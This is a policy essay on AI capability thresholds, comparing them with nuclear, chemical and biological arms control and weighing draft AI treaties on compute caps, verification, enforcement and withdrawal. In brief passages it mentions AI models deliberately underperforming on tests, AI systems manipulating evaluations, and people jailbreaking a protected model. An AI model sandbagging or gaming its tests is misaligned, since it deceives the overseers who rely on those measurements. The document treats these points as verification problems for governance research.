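When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests far above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow denied the charge. In 1977, the centre's scientific panel agreed that the estimates needed a correction for geology. To avoid underestimating Soviet tests, it chose a correction about half as large as the data suggested.

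In *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) gave the official correction as 0.2 units of magnitude and estimated that the right one for the main Kazakh site was about 0.45. With a correction of only 0.2, the legal 150-kiloton test in the example above would still look like one of about 245 kilotons. The panel had reduced the chance of missing a violation by making false accusations much more likely. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" breaches.

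The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the correction itself was the problem. In its account, the Carter administration adjusted the estimates in 1977 to avoid confronting Moscow, and tests of around 300 kilotons then counted as legal. But the geological effect was real. When the United States exploded an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

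A smaller doubt remained because, even with the full correction, Evernden and Marsh found that the largest Soviet tests averaged about 175 kilotons. Slight errors in the formula could explain the excess over the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests might come out above the limit, depending on the method. The same was true of about as many American tests. The study concluded that the Soviet pattern was consistent with compliance. Van der Vink directed the study, so his later article does not independently support it, but Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had reached the same conclusion.

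#### Random error and cheating

Correcting for geology still leaves random error. American officials described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Some told Congress that the Soviet Union could therefore test at 300 kilotons and appear to comply. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test would have less than a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 kilotons or below.

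A smaller violation is easier to hide once but hard to hide repeatedly. With the same error, a 200-kiloton test has about a 21% chance of appearing legal. If the errors are independent, the chance that three such tests all appear legal is 0.21³, or less than 1%. Weapons designers usually need more than one test, so a fairly inaccurate instrument can still expose a programme of cheating.

Combining methods also improves accuracy. If one method is accurate to within a factor of two, combining two independent methods of that quality narrows this to a factor of 1.6, and combining three narrows it to 1.5. This is a good argument for judging AI models by several measures, but only if the measures fail for different reasons, and a model that deliberately underperformed would probably do so on every test.

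Designers cannot predict the yield of a new bomb exactly, so the two governments also agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations, according to FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. Either side could ask for consultations about them. An AI threshold would need a similar rule, because developers can't predict exactly what a training run will produce, and the margins of error on capability scores are often wider than the gap between competing models.

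#### Why ratification took until 1990

The treaty's original protocol required each country to disclose the geology of its test sites and the yields of some past tests so that the other could calibrate its formula, but the exchange was due only on ratification. The US Senate withheld its consent partly because it doubted the measurements, and without ratification the United States did not get the data that would have improved them. The exchange did not take place until June 1988.

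President Reagan wanted American equipment at the Soviet site instead. The method, CORRTEX, uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration expected CORRTEX to be accurate within a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that calibrated seismometers could be about as accurate without requiring foreign staff at every test. In a joint experiment in Nevada in 1988, CORRTEX measured an American bomb at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while distant Soviet seismometers measured it at 140.

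Van der Vink and Paine argue that verification was mostly a pretext. Carter had set the treaty aside because he wanted a complete test ban. Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, opposed further limits, and a long argument over how to measure large tests postponed the question of whether to allow tests at all. In 1988, a former Pentagon official described colleagues who saw wasted time as a way to "stave off demands" for a full ban. Opponents of an AI agreement could use uncertainty about benchmarks in the same way, and benchmarks are harder to be sure of than measurements of nuclear tests were.

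The new verification rules allowed on-site measurement of any test planned to exceed 50 kilotons and on-site inspection of any test planned to exceed 35. Inspectors therefore had rights even over permitted tests well below the limit. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, but the last Soviet test had taken place on 24 October, so the rules never applied to a Soviet explosion.

The closest parallel in AI is the difficulty of comparing pretraining loss between companies. States could calibrate their measurements on a model that all of them had examined. Nearly all experts agreed that they could monitor nuclear tests above 10 kilotons even if the other side was trying to cheat, but nobody can yet say the same about any level of AI capability.

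### Significant quantities and the 20% line

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It uses thresholds called "significant quantities", the approximate amounts of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The thresholds are 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. They allow for manufacturing losses and are conventions more than physical limits; the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

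Inspectors use the significant quantity to set how large a loss of nuclear material they must be able to detect. For separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, they aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity within about a month, because a state with the right facilities could turn it into a weapon in weeks. The significant quantity does not limit how much a country may own. Japan legally owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, or some 5,500 significant quantities.

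The basic method is bookkeeping. Inspectors start with the opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with what is there. This works less well at large plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore also uses seals, cameras and surprise visits.

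The other number is 20%, the share of uranium-235 at or above which the IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched. Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, 3% to 5% of the uranium in most power reactors, and typically about 90% of the uranium in weapons.

About seven of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. Enrichment removes the others. If all seven stay in the product, it shrinks to 140 atoms at 5% uranium-235, 35 at 20% and about eight at 90%, so most of the removal happens early. By the standard formula for enrichment work, with 0.3% uranium-235 left in the waste, a plant has done about two thirds of the work needed for a weapon when it reaches 5%, and nine tenths when it reaches 20%.

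Drawing a line near 20% enrichment has a physical basis. A bare sphere of uranium metal at that level must weigh nearly 800 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, compared with about 50 kilograms at weapons grade, so a bomb would be impractically heavy. But nothing changes suddenly between 19% and 21%. Negotiators chose a round number in roughly the right range, and its roundness has helped it last, as Schelling's work on focal points would suggest.

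The 20% line is also a threshold in this sense, because crossing it doesn't by itself break the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran shows the difference that an explicit limit makes. Under a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran could enrich only to 3.67%, and inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was complying. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. By June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains some 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The estimate was widely known, but no agreement still in operation set out what should follow from it. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month.

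A capability threshold for AI would have the same problem with partly finished work as a limit on uranium enrichment. A state that stops enriching at 19.9% is most of the way to a weapon, and a developer that stops just short of a threshold keeps its staff, chips and methods. How far below the dangerous capability to set the threshold depends on how much warning the other parties need.

### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

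The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divides its members into two classes. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons. All the others promised never to acquire any and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

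In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. American security guarantees to allies and the cost of a weapons programme explain part of the difference, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty also gave governments a way to forgo the bomb while seeing that their neighbours did the same.

India refused to join the treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974, and has long complained that the treaty permanently divides states into those allowed nuclear weapons and those not, which Indian officials called "nuclear apartheid". The treaty's promise to disarm has no deadline. The world's stockpile has fallen from its Cold War peak to about 12,000 warheads, but none of the five nuclear states the treaty recognizes has given up its weapons. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined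 it.

Whether AI limits would deserve the same complaint depends on their form. A capability threshold that applied to everyone would bind the United States and China first, because their developers would reach it first, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempted the countries that were ahead. Controls on who may buy advanced chips are much more like the nuclear arrangement. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes such controls openly as a bargain in which states would get the chips if they regulated frontier AI to an agreed standard.

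#### North Korea

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors analysed samples from the plant and found signs that it had separated plutonium several times. Their finding was right, and it came 14 years before the country's first nuclear test.

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, suspended it, and announced it again in January 2003. Finke notes that the United Nations does not accept the withdrawal as legitimate, but its position made little practical difference. North Korea conducted its first nuclear test in October 2006. Inspectors had done their job, but other governments failed to find a response that was strong enough to change North Korea's mind and safe enough to use.

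#### Arms control in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had restricted the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. No comparable treaty has limited China's growing arsenal.

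Advocates of an AI treaty are therefore borrowing from a system in poor condition, though it has worked better in the past. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under inspection. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. As Fujimoto and Benz describe, experts built a detector that distinguished the two by the neutrons from their warheads, so neither had to be opened. The treaty failed three decades later for political as well as technical reasons.

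### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

The table compares the features that matter most for a limit.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | What chips and data centres restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Scarce physical material | Software that anyone holding it can copy | Scarce hardware that inspectors can count |
| Builders | State programmes | Mostly companies | Few builders, on large sites |
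| Uses | Civilian and military material differ in enrichment | One model serves both | Very little |
| Cost over time | Fairly stable | Falling quickly | Very little |

Nuclear material accounting can detect theft because stolen plutonium is missing from the inventory. Copying an AI model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Running a stolen copy also takes far fewer chips than the developer needed to train the model. Inspectors could monitor chips to detect new training runs, but they would find it much harder to detect copies of an existing model this way.

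Governments built the first nuclear bombs, while private companies lead in AI. Fujimoto and Benz fear that companies may give too little weight to national interests. Private ownership is more of a political problem than an obstacle to inspections. The IAEA already inspects privately owned nuclear plants under agreements with their governments, but a company with shareholders and customers loses revenue when a red line requires it to stop, and it can lobby against the rule.

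A power station and a bomb both need uranium, but at different levels of enrichment, so a state can have one without the other. A model that designs vaccines may use the same abilities to design a pathogen, and there is no equivalent of an enrichment level to separate the two uses. States could therefore offer one another the peaceful uses of AI in exchange for giving up the dangerous ones only by controlling who uses a model and for what.

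Zaidi and Dafoe add that nuclear weapons stop gaining much strategic value once a country can be sure of retaliating, which is the basis of mutual assured destruction. A cap of 1,550 warheads was acceptable because another thousand would have changed little. They see no similar point at which more capable AI stops adding much strategic value. A government that accepted a cap on AI capability might give up a great deal without knowing how much.

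A kilogram of plutonium can do roughly what it could in 1945, although better weapon designs need less of it. The number of chips needed for a given AI capability, however, falls every year. If training efficiency triples annually, a training run that needs 32,000 H100 chips would need only about 1,200 three years later. A comparable change for the IAEA would be its 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium falling to about 300 grams in the same period.

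#### What chips and data centres restore

Chips are the part of AI most like nuclear material. Belfield calculates that each item on the international control list for nuclear dual-use goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and are hard to hide. In 2024 he thought regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies.

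His argument assumes that progress depends on ever larger training runs, and he acknowledged that big improvements in algorithms would weaken it. That has partly happened, as Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models showed. Developers still need huge numbers of chips for their research as a whole, so counting chips remains a good way to see who could be working at the frontier, though it is a much weaker guide to what they have built.

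To verify a capability threshold, inspectors would have to examine the AI models. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can repeat and judge by objective standards. Research into the inner workings of neural networks does not yet produce evidence that experts from rival countries would all accept.

### What the chemical and biological treaties add

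The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 covers chemicals with ordinary industrial uses, such as chlorine, which factories use to make plastics and armies have used to kill soldiers. It therefore bans toxic chemicals by purpose, allowing states to have them for peaceful uses in types and amounts that fit those uses. Inspectors visit chemical plants as well as military sites, and in 2023 they confirmed that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed. Syria joined in 2013 but concealed part of its programme and continued to use chemical weapons. A ban by purpose suits a technology with many good uses, but it relies on inspectors to work out what the owner intends.

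The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, signed it, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. Biology is in some ways closer to AI than nuclear technology is, because a laboratory can grow a large stock of a pathogen from a tiny sample, the same equipment makes vaccines, and the work may need only a small building.

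## What an agreement based on a threshold would contain

An agreement based on a capability threshold must specify what triggers its obligations, what the parties must then do, how others check that they comply, what happens after a breach, and when the limits end. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* proposes that any treaty include a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification, and an independent body appointed by the parties to oversee it. It leaves licences and penalties to national governments and proposes no way of loosening a limit, since a red line is supposed to hold in all circumstances.

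*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), goes into much more detail. Its fifteen draft articles are meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It develops an older idea that appeared in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), which proposed banning AI development above an agreed amount of compute and called for emergency plans and talks on an enforcement agency.

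One scenario tests most of these designs. States A and B lead in AI and sign an agreement. State C is some way behind, doesn't sign, and acquires 40,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100. A state like C is plausible. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

### What triggers the obligations

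The MIRI draft sets three compute thresholds. It estimates that 16 H100s, using a fast, low-precision number format, would take about a week to reach the lowest threshold and two years to reach the highest. The other times in the table scale from those figures and ignore the efficiency lost when more chips are linked together.

| Operations | Rule above this level | 16 chips | 400 chips | 40,000 chips |
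|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Training needs approval and monitoring | 7 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10²³ | No further training of models that predate the agreement | 73 days | 3 days | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | No training at all | 2 years | 29 days | 7 hours |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability, but nobody can confidently predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. They set the ban's threshold below the level of the best models of 2025 to leave a margin for error. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in training, and between 50 and 100 existing models were already above the threshold. Many of those models have published weights, which nobody can withdraw, so the draft limits how much further anyone may train them.

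The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so in practice the draft relies entirely on its numerical limits and presumes that any unauthorised training above them aims at superintelligence.

Belfield builds on the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which triggers scrutiny instead of a ban, and expects governments to raise it over time so that it covers only a few of the largest models. This would keep the burden on industry small. But as training methods improve, developers can train more capable models with the same number of operations, so even a fixed threshold becomes less strict over time. Raising it would let still more capable models avoid scrutiny.

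Shlomit Wagman, who chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, would use warning signs instead of a single limit. In Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, the possible signs include:

- rapid growth in how much AI research AI does on its own
- increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests
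- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
- unusual increases in computing power
- development methods that make it much harder for people to see what a system is doing.

When the signs show that a dangerous capability is approaching faster than safeguards can keep up, specified development steps would slow or pause before anyone reaches it. Wagman thinks this is more realistic than negotiating a permanent limit on the pace of development, because the two governments would only have to agree on which catastrophes to avoid.

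These signs indicate the danger more directly than a count of operations does, but they are harder to turn into obligations. Negotiators would need a figure for "rapid", and computing power is the only sign on the list that a rival could observe from outside. They would also have to decide what happens when A's models show the signs and B's don't. If only A has to pause, B catches up, which gives A a reason to hide its results. If both have to pause, B has to stop because of A's progress.

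C has not accepted any of these triggers, but its chips would still set off some of them. A sudden purchase of 40,000 chips is one of Wagman's warning signs, and the MIRI draft allows only its parties to own large clusters. Either would give A and B grounds to react before C trained anything.

### What the parties must do

Under the MIRI draft, a developer planning a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to submit all its training code and data beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the run could use only techniques on an approved list. The draft allows exemptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars, if neither country vetoes them.

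Parties would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000) into declared facilities. The owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models, so the services people use today would continue.

The hardest duty would be restricting research, because better methods would let developers train more capable AI without exceeding the cap. Parties would have to restrict work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, allows training outside monitored sites, or improves AI chips. They could not fund, teach or publish any research in the prohibited category. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they are right that their cap would not last without these restrictions. An agreement that did not restrict research would have to keep lowering its limit until it covered hardware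 that ordinary people own.

Under Belfield's much less demanding proposal, developers would notify their government before a frontier training run, and later submit a risk assessment or even obtain approval. They would also protect their model weights and share the results of safety tests. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would harmonise these national rules and monitor compliance. Like the IAEA, it would also promote the technology and share its benefits.

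Under Belfield's plan, A and B could therefore keep building more capable models as long as regulators accepted that each one was safe. That makes sense if regulators can tell whether a model is safe. Scher and colleagues want a halt because they think nobody can tell yet, including an international body. The choice between the two designs depends mostly on whether regulators can judge safety, which better drafting would not settle.

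Both designs rely on keeping chips away from states outside the agreement. Under the MIRI draft, parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to those states. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar a state from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified its regulatory regime. These controls are feasible because so few companies make the chips and the equipment. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on them.

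But in this scenario C already has its chips, perhaps because it bought them before the agreement or smuggled them in. Export controls can only stop it from replacing them. AI chips typically stay in use for a few years, so C would gradually lose computing capacity. But it needs only a month to perform 10²⁶ operations.

A and B could also invite C to join. Under the MIRI draft, C could keep its chips in monitored facilities but could not train models above the cap, which would defeat most of its purpose in buying them. Belfield's plan is a much better offer for C because it would let C train a frontier model under supervision and keep importing chips, but anyone who thinks that no state should train such models would consider it a worse result.

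### How compliance is checked

The parties to the MIRI draft would give a technical body a register of their large clusters, update it every 90 days, and accept continuous monitoring at each site. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that it gives the same results. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so a low limit would largely prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. If the technical body could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

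Research is harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are essential. Officials would interview them, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. These measures would probably reveal large projects, but Scher and colleagues concede that an alternative approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

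Suspicions about an undeclared site would lead to a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections a year in any one country. Each inspection would need the consent of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft is modelled, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. With that rule, neither member of a council of two could stop an inspection alone. The draft partly makes up for the veto by having the United States and China each run an independent intelligence effort with full access to the technical body's data, and a refusal would itself be suspicious.

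Belfield's agency would begin with much lighter checks, such as comparing what companies publish with what they promised. It could then send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A late answer might mean the chip was busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor would learn nothing about the content of its work. The agency would audit data centres in the last of five phases. Belfield points out that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that its inspections became intrusive later. The comparison is fair, but Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build, and OpenAI's loss figures suggest that developers could pass several capability limits in one year.

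Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable, with consequences serious enough that complying becomes the rational choice. This lowers the standard that inspectors have to meet, but the two parties must still let each other inspect. Chatham House, a British think tank, counts China's difficulty with verification provisions among the structural barriers to any agreement with the United States.

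No inspector would have a right to enter C. A and B would depend on satellites, sales records, informants and measurements of electricity use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, so the agencies would probably find C's 40,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

This exposes a problem with a very low cap. With 400 chips, costing about $12.5 million at the paper's prices, C could perform 10²⁴ operations in a month at a site that might go unnoticed. A model trained with that much computation should be fairly harmless with today's methods, which is what the low cap is meant to ensure. But the restrictions on research would not bind C, so it could improve its methods and train a better model on the same 400 chips every year.

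### What follows a breach

Under the MIRI draft, if A suspects B of breaking the agreement, B has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then order extra monitoring, make B give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls protective actions. But B sits on the council and can veto any of these measures.

The main enforcement power is in another article, which allows any party with credible evidence of a forbidden project to take its own protective actions, including sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips, and air strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, these are a last resort after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The state that acts must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate if it stays within the rules. The council reviews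 each action only afterwards.

Between A and B, this arrangement comes close to the mutual sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, and improves on it by adding an agreed trigger and inspectors to look for it. But a promise not to retaliate against an air strike gives little assurance once the strike happens, especially between nuclear powers.

The same article applies to states that never signed, so A could bomb C's data centre. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", but training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. C has also made no promise not to retaliate. A and B can probably force C to stop if it is a small country, but if it has nuclear weapons, the draft offers little beyond sanctions, which did not stop North Korea from building its own.

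In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) proposes enforcement through markets. Expert panels from the public and private sectors would judge companies and states by outcomes, because technical rules go out of date within months. Those that complied would gain trust and market access, while the rest would face rising costs. Wagman prefers finance to nuclear weapons as a precedent because AI companies, like banks, are private and operate across borders.

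The FATF shows how this can work without a treaty. It reviews each country's rules and publishes lists of the countries that fall short. Foreign banks then treat business with those countries as risky. More than 120 countries have adopted its cryptocurrency framework, which Wagman helped to shape.

The method has been weaker against states that are powerful or willing to be isolated. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the FATF suspended Russia's membership but repeatedly declined to put it on the blacklist, despite Ukraine's requests. North Korea has been on that list for more than a decade. An understanding between the United States and China would be essential, as Wagman says, because no coalition could easily shut either out of world trade.

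Market pressure would probably work on C if it depended on exports and wanted AI mainly for its economy, but it would be slow. The FATF usually gives a country about a year to fix its problems before listing it, and C could build a data centre and finish training in less time. So A and B would have to agree on the penalties in advance and impose them when C bought the chips.

Finke makes the most pessimistic assumption about A and B themselves. Signatories could not switch off each other's chips, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Their compliance would also depend heavily on how they expect the limits to end, because a state that sees no acceptable way out has more reason to cheat.

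### How limits are loosened or ended

Finke looked for precedents in eight treaties or treaty regimes. Four concern nuclear arms: the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships, and the Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons. The Paris Agreement on climate change and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, with its Montreal Protocol, protect the environment. None of the eight sets criteria for ending once its purpose has been met. Their provisions on ending mainly set out how a dissatisfied state can leave.

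Treaties against nuclear or biological weapons can do without such criteria, because nobody expects those weapons to become safe. Most proposals to limit AI do expect the limits to end, since a limit also costs whatever benefits better AI would bring. Finke proposes judging any condition for relaxing a compute limit by four standards:

- **Accuracy:** it is met only when the risks really have been dealt with, even if companies work hard to satisfy it on paper.
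- **Verifiability:** everyone can tell whether it has been met.
- **Sovereignty:** states keep a plausible way out if their own assessment changes.
- **Precedent:** something similar has worked in an earlier treaty.

These criteria conflict, because progress in safety research matters most but is very hard to measure. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. For this ranking, Finke assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect large economic gains from it. Greater expected gains make accuracy more important, because more depends on recognising when it is safe to proceed. The table gives Finke's grades.

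| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
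| Conditions to be agreed later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

A record without incidents is a weaker condition for lifting the limit than it appears in the table. While the limit holds, such a record shows only that the permitted models are safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose. If the condition is instead a global project that a particular state must join, that state can keep the limit in force by staying out.

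Progress in preparedness is the only condition that Finke grades high for accuracy, but nobody has turned it into a workable test. An expert council could judge it, although governments might weigh unemployment against extinction differently. A technical test could mislead, as did one that Finke describes. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

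Finke therefore recommends postponing the question. The limit would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions for loosening it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The parties would then have to accept those conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the limit by two years or let the agreement end. The proposal is modelled on the Vienna Convention, in which states first committed themselves to research on the ozone layer and left binding cuts until later. AI moves too fast for that order, so the restrictions would start at once and only the conditions for loosening them would be settled later.

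Scher and colleagues suggest conditions of their own, including several years of successful alignment research, a consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored AI project, but the articles of their draft agreement contain none of these. The agreement would have no end date, the parties would review it every three years, and the United States and China would both have to consent to any lasting change in the thresholds.

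The two plans therefore have opposite outcomes when A and B disagree. Suppose that after five years A wants to keep the limit and B wants to lift it. Under Finke's plan, the limit lapses if B rejects the proposed conditions and refuses an extension, whereas under the MIRI draft A can keep the limit in place by refusing any change. Finke's plan is easier to sign because it doesn't bind anyone indefinitely, but developers could spend the fifth year preparing for the limit to end, which adds to the overhang. If the danger is as great as either plan assumes, the limit should stay in place when parties disagree. A compromise could keep the limit by default but let a large majority of parties lift it, so that no single state could hold the others to it indefinitely.

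Finke notes that a restriction on capability itself might need no such conditions. A rule against systems that can replicate on their own, for example, could be permanent, because it forbids the danger itself rather than a proxy for it. But nobody has defined such capabilities in a way that would withstand determined attempts to get around the definition.

### Leaving the agreement

Most of the treaties in Finke's survey let a state withdraw after a notice period. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months, START required six, the treaty banning nuclear weapons requires twelve, and the Washington Naval Treaty required two years. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement, which is shorter than the notice period in almost three quarters of the 86 agreements in an earlier study.

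The notice period for A and B should be no longer than the time a state like C would need to build a data centre, once it has acquired the chips for a training run at the agreed limit. A and B would then be free of the limit in time to stay ahead. The shortest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months, but Finke uses four months because one developer completed a frontier data centre in about that time.

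If A gives notice in the month that C starts building, A can resume training in month four, just as C's site could open. If A takes three months to discover the site, it can't resume until month seven. That may still be early enough, since C has to train its model and A starts with better methods.

The calculation assumes a limit roughly equal to what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. It doesn't fit the cap in the MIRI draft, which C could reach with 400 chips in an existing building. Finke acknowledges that smaller restricted data centres could take less time to build. With a very low cap, no practical notice period would be short enough.

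Withdrawal also protects A's lead more than its safety. Once A leaves, B has little reason to stay, and the two most capable developers start racing again because a third has begun to catch up. Withdrawing makes sense if the main fear is that C will dominate them, but it makes less sense if the fear is that somebody will lose control of an AI system, because three countries training without limits are more dangerous than one.

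Scher and colleagues' proposal makes leaving much harder. A state must give 12 months' notice, hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment during that time, and accept that the others may still attack it if it works towards superintelligence. This removes the temptation to leave and race, so the only response to C is to stop it. Few governments would give up their AI industry on those terms unless already convinced that the alternative was catastrophe. The proposal also mentions stronger measures, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences.

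Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. How easily A and B should be able to leave the agreement therefore depends largely on whether they can keep C from getting advanced chips, and they could start restricting C's access before agreeing on any threshold.

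## Objections to making the threshold a global priority

Calls to make a threshold a global priority combine three claims: that AI needs a capability threshold, that governments should treat it as urgent, and that they should agree on it internationally. A government can accept one of these claims and reject another. It might want limits on AI but consider malaria more urgent, or think that each country should set its own limits.

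### Present harms and development come first

India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that governing AI also means ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. In July 2024, more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution at the UN General Assembly on helping developing countries build up their AI capacity. The September 2026 call for control of frontier models had signatories from only 20 countries at its launch. Co-sponsoring a resolution requires almost nothing of a government, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in commitment, but it does show that more governments want to discuss AI capacity than control of frontier models.

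For many governments, getting a fair share of AI's benefits is more pressing than agreeing on a capability threshold. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer and note that much of the AI policy there aims at such a share, through computing power, skills and tools in local languages. The Center for Global AI Innovation Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai similarly lists job disruption and digital divides alongside misuse, and treats AI governance as part of national development. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* argues for a ban but concedes that nations "desperately compete to secure investment" from the companies a ban would restrain.

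Some of the resentment is about who writes the rules. Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji, cited by Schwab and colleagues, document how international AI governance has sidelined the priorities of most of the world's population. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI convention, of which five were Latin American and the rest were high-income countries. No African, South Asian or Southeast Asian state took part. Cameroon and Ghana became observers only in 2025, after the text was finished.

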